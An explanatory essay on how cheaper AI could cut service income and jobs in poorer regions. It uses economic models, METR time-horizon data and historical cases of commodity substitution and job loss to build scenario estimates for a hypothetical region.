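Imagine a city that earns most of its income by answering calls for American banks, at $3 a call. An American AI firm then offers to handle the same calls for $1, and the banks think a human voice is worth another $1 to their customers. The most the city can now charge is $2 a call. If its call centres cannot cut their costs by a third, they will close. The banks keep the saving or pass it on to their customers, and the AI firm keeps its profit. All of them are in the United States, so the city's government gets no tax from them, and its workers cannot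 easily apply for jobs with them. Chile's nitrate provinces were in much the same position when German factories took their customers.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, extend this reasoning to whole countries. In their model, a poor country owns nothing but labour, which it exports in the form of simple goods. Richer countries combine labour, *L*, with capital, *K*, to produce the world's output:

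*Y* = *K*^α × *L*^(1 − α).

Capital earns the share α of all income and labour earns the rest. The poor country's terms of trade are the amount that one more unit of labour adds to output:

(1 − α) × *Y* / *L*.

Automation lets capital take over some of labour's tasks, which raises α. World output grows but labour's share of it shrinks, so whether the poor country gains depends on which effect is larger. If the world has three units of capital for each unit of labour and automation raises α from 0.4 to 0.5, output rises by about 12 percent, but the price of labour falls by 7 percent and the poor country is worse off. With eight units of capital for each unit of labour, the same innovation would raise the price of labour by almost 3 percent, because labour would be so scarce that saving some of it would make the rest much more productive. Because the units are arbitrary, we cannot look up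 whether the real world has enough capital relative to labour for the price of labour to rise.

The loss may be temporary, because higher returns encourage owners to build up more capital, which in this simple model eventually leaves workers better off. But if production also needs a resource in fixed supply, such as land, the owners of that resource may take the gains and leave workers permanently poorer.

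Within one country, a government could tax the winners and compensate the losers. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no institution can do this across borders. The producer countries that asked the United Nations to limit synthetics in the 1970s faced the same problem. AI may also concentrate profits more than synthetics did, because a firm can serve one more customer at almost no extra cost, which favours a few dominant firms in a few countries.

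The model needs some adjustment for India. It counts skilled workers' training as a kind of capital, which puts programmers among the winners, and its main example of a loser is a country that exports textiles. Korinek and Stiglitz wrote in 2021, before AI could do much programming, but the mechanism still works if programmers are the labour that AI replaces. In the model, a country with enough capital of its own can also gain overall from automation, so India could become richer while Bengaluru lost income.

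### Cheaper AI and informal work

Workers who lose formal jobs in poorer countries often turn to informal ones, with no contract or social protection. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) models this for a typical Latin American economy, where about half of all workers are informal. In the model, formal firms use machinery, workers and imported AI, informal businesses use only labour, and people move freely between the two.

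The result depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how much firms change their mix of AI and workers when relative prices change. If AI becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to wages, the amount of AI per worker rises by roughly 10 × σ percent. The elasticity was extremely high for cotton printers choosing between natural and synthetic indigo. Nobody has estimated it directly for AI and workers in Latin America, so Montes-Rojas and his colleagues try values from 0.8 to 1.6, based on indirect evidence.

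In the model, when σ is above 1, cheaper AI reduces demand for formal workers, and the informal sector takes in those who lose their jobs. When σ is below 1, cheaper AI increases formal employment. The informal sector protects people from unemployment better than it protects their incomes. Under the model's assumptions, a 10 percent increase in informal workers would reduce the output of an additional worker by about 3 percent, and the price of informal goods could also fall. The model treats the country as a single household, so it cannot show which workers lose.

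A dividing line of 1 is too simple for a region that sells a service, because jobs also depend on how much more customers buy when the service becomes cheaper. If wages stay the same and the change is small, then

change in jobs ≈ AI's share of costs × (σ − ε) × change in AI's price,

where ε is the percentage by which sales rise when the price of the service falls by 1 percent. Suppose AI makes up 20 percent of costs and becomes 10 percent cheaper, and σ is 1.5. If ε is 0.5, jobs fall by 2 percent. If ε is 2, they rise by 1 percent. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) derives a similar condition for a whole economy. Labour's share of income falls whenever σ is above 1, but wages fall only when σ is above 1/α, which would be 3 if capital earned a third of income.

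A simulation in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people also shows the importance of demand. In *Displacement Is Endogenous*, Fofanah (2026) found that AI workers that cost 70 percent of the human wage raised unemployment by 4.1 percentage points, while those that cost the same as people raised it by 9.2 points. Cheaper AI raised unemployment less because firms cut their prices and expanded. When AI cost the same as people, all the job losses came from reduced hiring rather than dismissals.

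This suggests that cheaper AI could hurt Manila's call centres more than Bengaluru's software firms. A bank's customers are unlikely to call more often just because each call costs the bank less, but firms may well order more software when it becomes cheaper.

### How a job differs from a crop

AI does some of a job's tasks well and others badly, so job losses should be smaller than they were when synthetics replaced a uniform good like nitrate. But employers can often regroup the remaining tasks into fewer jobs. If AI takes over 60 percent of the work of 100 call-centre agents, the remaining work may need only 40 people.

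*How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026), a study from the Centre for Responsible AI, divides jobs into those where people still do most of the work with AI's help and those where AI has taken over most of the skills and people mainly check its output. Every job in the study's sample, which included outsourced office work and software engineering, had changed in some way, but none had disappeared. This is only partly reassuring, because an occupation can survive with half its former staff.

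Service firms can also use AI, whereas the planters of Bihar could not make synthetic dye. Infosys can use it to offer clients a cheaper service, much as Surat's polishers took up lab-grown stones. This keeps some revenue in the region, but staff the firm no longer needs must still find other jobs. The advantage disappears if clients buy AI directly instead of hiring the firm.

Unlike a mine, workers can retrain or move, which reduces their losses, though by less than policymakers often hope. *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* (2024) warns that retraining has often failed to raise people's pay in the long term. Moving helps the worker more than the region. A programmer who leaves Pune for Singapore may keep her income, but Pune's landlords and shops lose her business.

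AI is also more dangerous to regional jobs than a synthetic dye because it improves faster. German firms kept cutting the cost of indigo after 1897, but they had to build and improve chemical plants to do so, while an AI company can replace the model behind a service for all its customers at once. The price ceiling may therefore fall again before a region has adjusted to the previous fall. AI also needs no factory in each market, but this difference matters less because a few German plants already supplied dyers around the world, and AI still needs data centres, which take time and money to build.

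The second is that AI may take the jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move into. Bihar's tenants could grow wheat, Chilean miners could look for work in copper, and Malaysian planters had oil palm. Suppose a city has 100 workers, of whom 20 answer calls, 30 do other office work and 50 do physical work. If the call centres dismiss half their staff, the city's other employers must increase their workforce by 12.5 percent to absorb the ten people. If AI also removes three of the other office jobs and prevents new ones from being added, 13 people need physical work, and the number of physical jobs must grow by 26 percent.

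Displaced workers will still have some work to move into. Korinek and Stiglitz expect elder care and building renewable energy to need many people for some time. New occupations will also appear. Montes-Rojas and his colleagues cite research showing that most Americans now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. But those occupations appeared over eight decades, and a call-centre agent who loses a job needs another within months.

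The supply of other jobs probably matters more than the rest of these differences, as it did for workers in the commodity cases. Those cases will probably exaggerate the harm to workers if AI affects only a few kinds of work, but they will understate it if AI affects most office work within a few years.

### How quickly AI is improving

The best-known measure of AI's progress is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human task time. The horizon is the human task time at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

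METR's November report, by Kinniment and colleagues, found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. If that continued, the longest horizon of a public model would grow from 27 hours to about 270, or nearly seven working weeks, by November 2027.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's calculation while allowing for errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The same proportional increase in the horizon can also vary in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that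 a tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 was much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

### Why ability is not adoption

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why even a time horizon of a full working day would not let AI automate every job. The human completion times come from people new to the task, who are slower than an employee familiar with the project. Almost all the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, so the results apply more to Bengaluru's work than to Manila's. The tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, while most jobs involve other people and vaguer goals.

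AI is weaker at work that depends on judgement. In one of METR's tests, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, although they had improved in a year from clearly below METR's standard to borderline above it (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

A similar gap appears in real work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on tasks their own staff gave to AI. It used a success threshold of 80 percent instead of 50. For the same models, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The figures imply an internal horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI. But these were research tasks, and much of the software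 maintenance that Indian firms sell is more routine.

A time horizon is more like the date a commodity substitute was first made in a laboratory than its market share. It shows that a substitute can exist, but employers still have to rearrange their work around it. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found productivity gains of 20 to 60 percent in controlled trials and 15 to 30 percent in field experiments, and generally smaller gains in studies of ordinary use.

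Adoption can also begin before a model is reliable on average. METR describes a version of GPT-5 with a time horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who can identify the tasks it reliably completes can give them to AI immediately.

### What forecasters expect

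Forecasts of AI's abilities differ widely even over short periods. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a January 2026 median forecast of 24 hours for the longest METR time horizon at the end of the year. Cotra put a 20 percent chance on a horizon under about 15 hours and a 20 percent chance on one over about 40. By March a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, and she called her forecast much too conservative. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is close to her original median, but METR had added harder tasks by then, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

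Other forecasts are far more dramatic. Naam notes that in the AI 2027 scenario, AI does tasks by next year that would take people years, but he thinks the data from OpenAI and Google contradict it. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends will remain difficult to establish for work whose quality is hard to check, so both views could remain plausible.

Estimates of job losses vary as much. Korinek and Stiglitz list studies from the late 2010s in which the share of jobs that automation might replace ranged from 9 percent to almost half. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that unemployment could rise rapidly as entry-level jobs disappeared. The older studies mostly estimated what machines could do, without a firm date, and Amodei was speaking of the whole economy. A regional government would have to turn such forecasts into an estimate for its own industries, and the commodity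 cases offer one way to try.

### One region on three paths

A hypothetical region has an income of 100 a year. Customer support for foreign firms provides 10 of that income and 10% of jobs. In this example, the rest of the economy stays the same for ten years after AI support goes on sale.

If support work follows the path of indigo, most clients prefer the AI. India's indigo exports fell to about a fifth of their former volume in ten years, and the price fell by about 20 percent in the first five. If support work sees the same declines and its price then holds steady, support income falls from 10 to 10 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.6.

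On a rubber-like path, the market doubles and people keep the work that AI does badly, so their sales volume rises by 50 percent, as rubber growers' did in the 1960s. If their price falls by 30 percent and AI tools double each worker's output, support income rises from 10 to 10 × 1.5 × 0.7 = 10.5, but the region needs only 7.5 workers instead of ten.

If AI follows the path of vanilla, it will serve a large, low-priced market while some clients pay much more for a person. Vanilla output has grown about tenfold since the 1890s, or about 20 percent a decade. If the price holds steady, support income rises to 12 after a decade of such growth. If the price then falls by 40 percent, as it did for Madagascar's vanilla in 2025, support income drops to 7.2.

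| After ten years | Support income | Support jobs | Income of the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10.0 | 10.0 | 100.0 |
| Indigo-like | 1.6 | 2.0 | 91.6 |
| Rubber-like | 10.5 | 7.5 | 100.5 |
| Vanilla-like, ordinary year | 12.0 | 12.0 | 102.0 |
| Vanilla-like, bad year | 7.2 | 12.0 | 97.2 |

The region could lose more than 8 percent of its income or gain 2 percent, a range about as large as the support industry's entire share of regional income. Income is also a poor guide to jobs, since on the rubber-like path the region becomes slightly richer even though a quarter of its support workers lose their jobs.

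The average of the three paths, using the ordinary year for vanilla, depends heavily on the probability given to each. Equal weights give a 2 percent fall in the region's income, while a 60 percent chance of the indigo-like path and 20 percent for each of the others gives a 4.5 percent fall. These weights cannot be taken from the historical cases, because historians remember collapses more often than survivals. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that even a 10 percent chance of severe disruption deserves serious preparation. That seems right for this region, which would lose far more income on the worst path than it would gain on the best.

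A few observations in the first two years would narrow the range of forecasts. If human support work declined at the pace of indigo's first five years, its volume would be down by about 22 percent by then. It would be up by 8 percent on the rubber-like path and by 4 percent on the vanilla-like path, so volume alone would hardly distinguish those two. Prices would distinguish them better. On the rubber-like path, clients renewing their contracts would pay about 7 percent less for the same work, while on the vanilla-like path some would accept the old price after trying AI.

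Steady volume would not rule out a later collapse, because Chile's nitrate exports held up for years while its market share shrank. The region should also ask clients what share of their support work AI handles. Finally, it should record what workers earn a year after leaving the industry.

### Weavers, Chinese imports and coal

Other episodes of job loss have better records of workers than the commodity cases do. The oldest is the decline of Britain's handloom weavers. Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026) recounts that factories mechanised spinning first, and weavers gained because yarn became cheaper. Then the power loom mechanised weaving too, and the weavers' wages and working conditions deteriorated. The economist David Ricardo had believed that machines would benefit workers, but changed his mind, probably because of what happened in textiles.

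Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, stress that cotton weavers' real wages did not rise for decades, although cotton had become one of Britain's largest industries. The records of indigo and nitrate cover exports much better than wages, so they cannot show such a long stagnation in wages. The weavers' history is also a reason not to read too much into AI's early effects. A programmer who works faster with an AI assistant today may be like a weaver in the early years of cheap yarn. Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that automation raises wages only if it comes with new tasks for workers or enough hiring in related industries, and that wages are unlikely to rise if workers cannot push for a share of the gains.

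Indian weavers also lost sales to British mills, which were on another continent. Colon (2024), in *For an AI Lesson, India Must Look Back — 300 Years*, describes a Bloomberg column by Andy Mukherjee that compares the Indian weaving industry with India's technology outsourcing today. Bengaluru's position is closer to that of the Indian weavers than to that of the British weavers, who lived in the country that taxed the mills.

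The best measurements of how job loss affects regions come from the rise of imports from China. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared 722 US local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. Places that had specialised in goods such as furniture and toys faced far more Chinese competition than others. For every additional $1,000 of imports per worker, the share of working-age people with manufacturing jobs fell by about 0.6 percentage points. More people left the labour force than became unemployed, and few moved away. In a later study, the same economists found that the damage was still visible in 2019, about a decade after Chinese competition had levelled off.

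Researchers could also use social security records to follow individual Americans from one employer to another, which nobody can do for the labourers of Champaran or Tarapacá. Between 1992 and 2007, workers in heavily exposed industries earned almost half a year's pay less in total than similar workers in less exposed ones. Low-paid workers lost the most, while well-paid ones often moved to other employers with little loss of earnings. If AI has similar effects, a region's average income might not reveal large losses among its junior staff.

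Britain's coalfields lost most of the jobs in their main industry in the 1980s and early 1990s, but registered unemployment rose surprisingly little. Beatty and Fothergill found in the 1990s that many former miners had left the labour force, often on sickness benefits. Some of Tarapacá's missing workers may have left the labour force in the same way, but the census there counted people, not jobs. A government that tracks only the unemployment rate could miss much of the damage from AI.

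Coal also provides an estimate of how job losses affect other local businesses. Black, McKinnish and Sanders (2005) studied four American states in and around Appalachia and found that for every ten coal jobs lost in the bust of the 1980s, about 3.5 more disappeared in construction, shops and services. At that rate, the loss of eight support jobs on the invented region's indigo-like path would lead to the loss of nearly three others. Relative to their neighbours, call-centre workers earn less than American miners did, so the true number could be smaller.

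Industrial robots are a closer precedent for AI because workers were competing with machines. Montes-Rojas and his colleagues cite a comparison of American regions in which one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. But robots, like Chinese imports and coal closures, mostly displaced manual work, and offices could still hire. None of these precedents can show how workers would fare if AI removed many of the office jobs at the same time.
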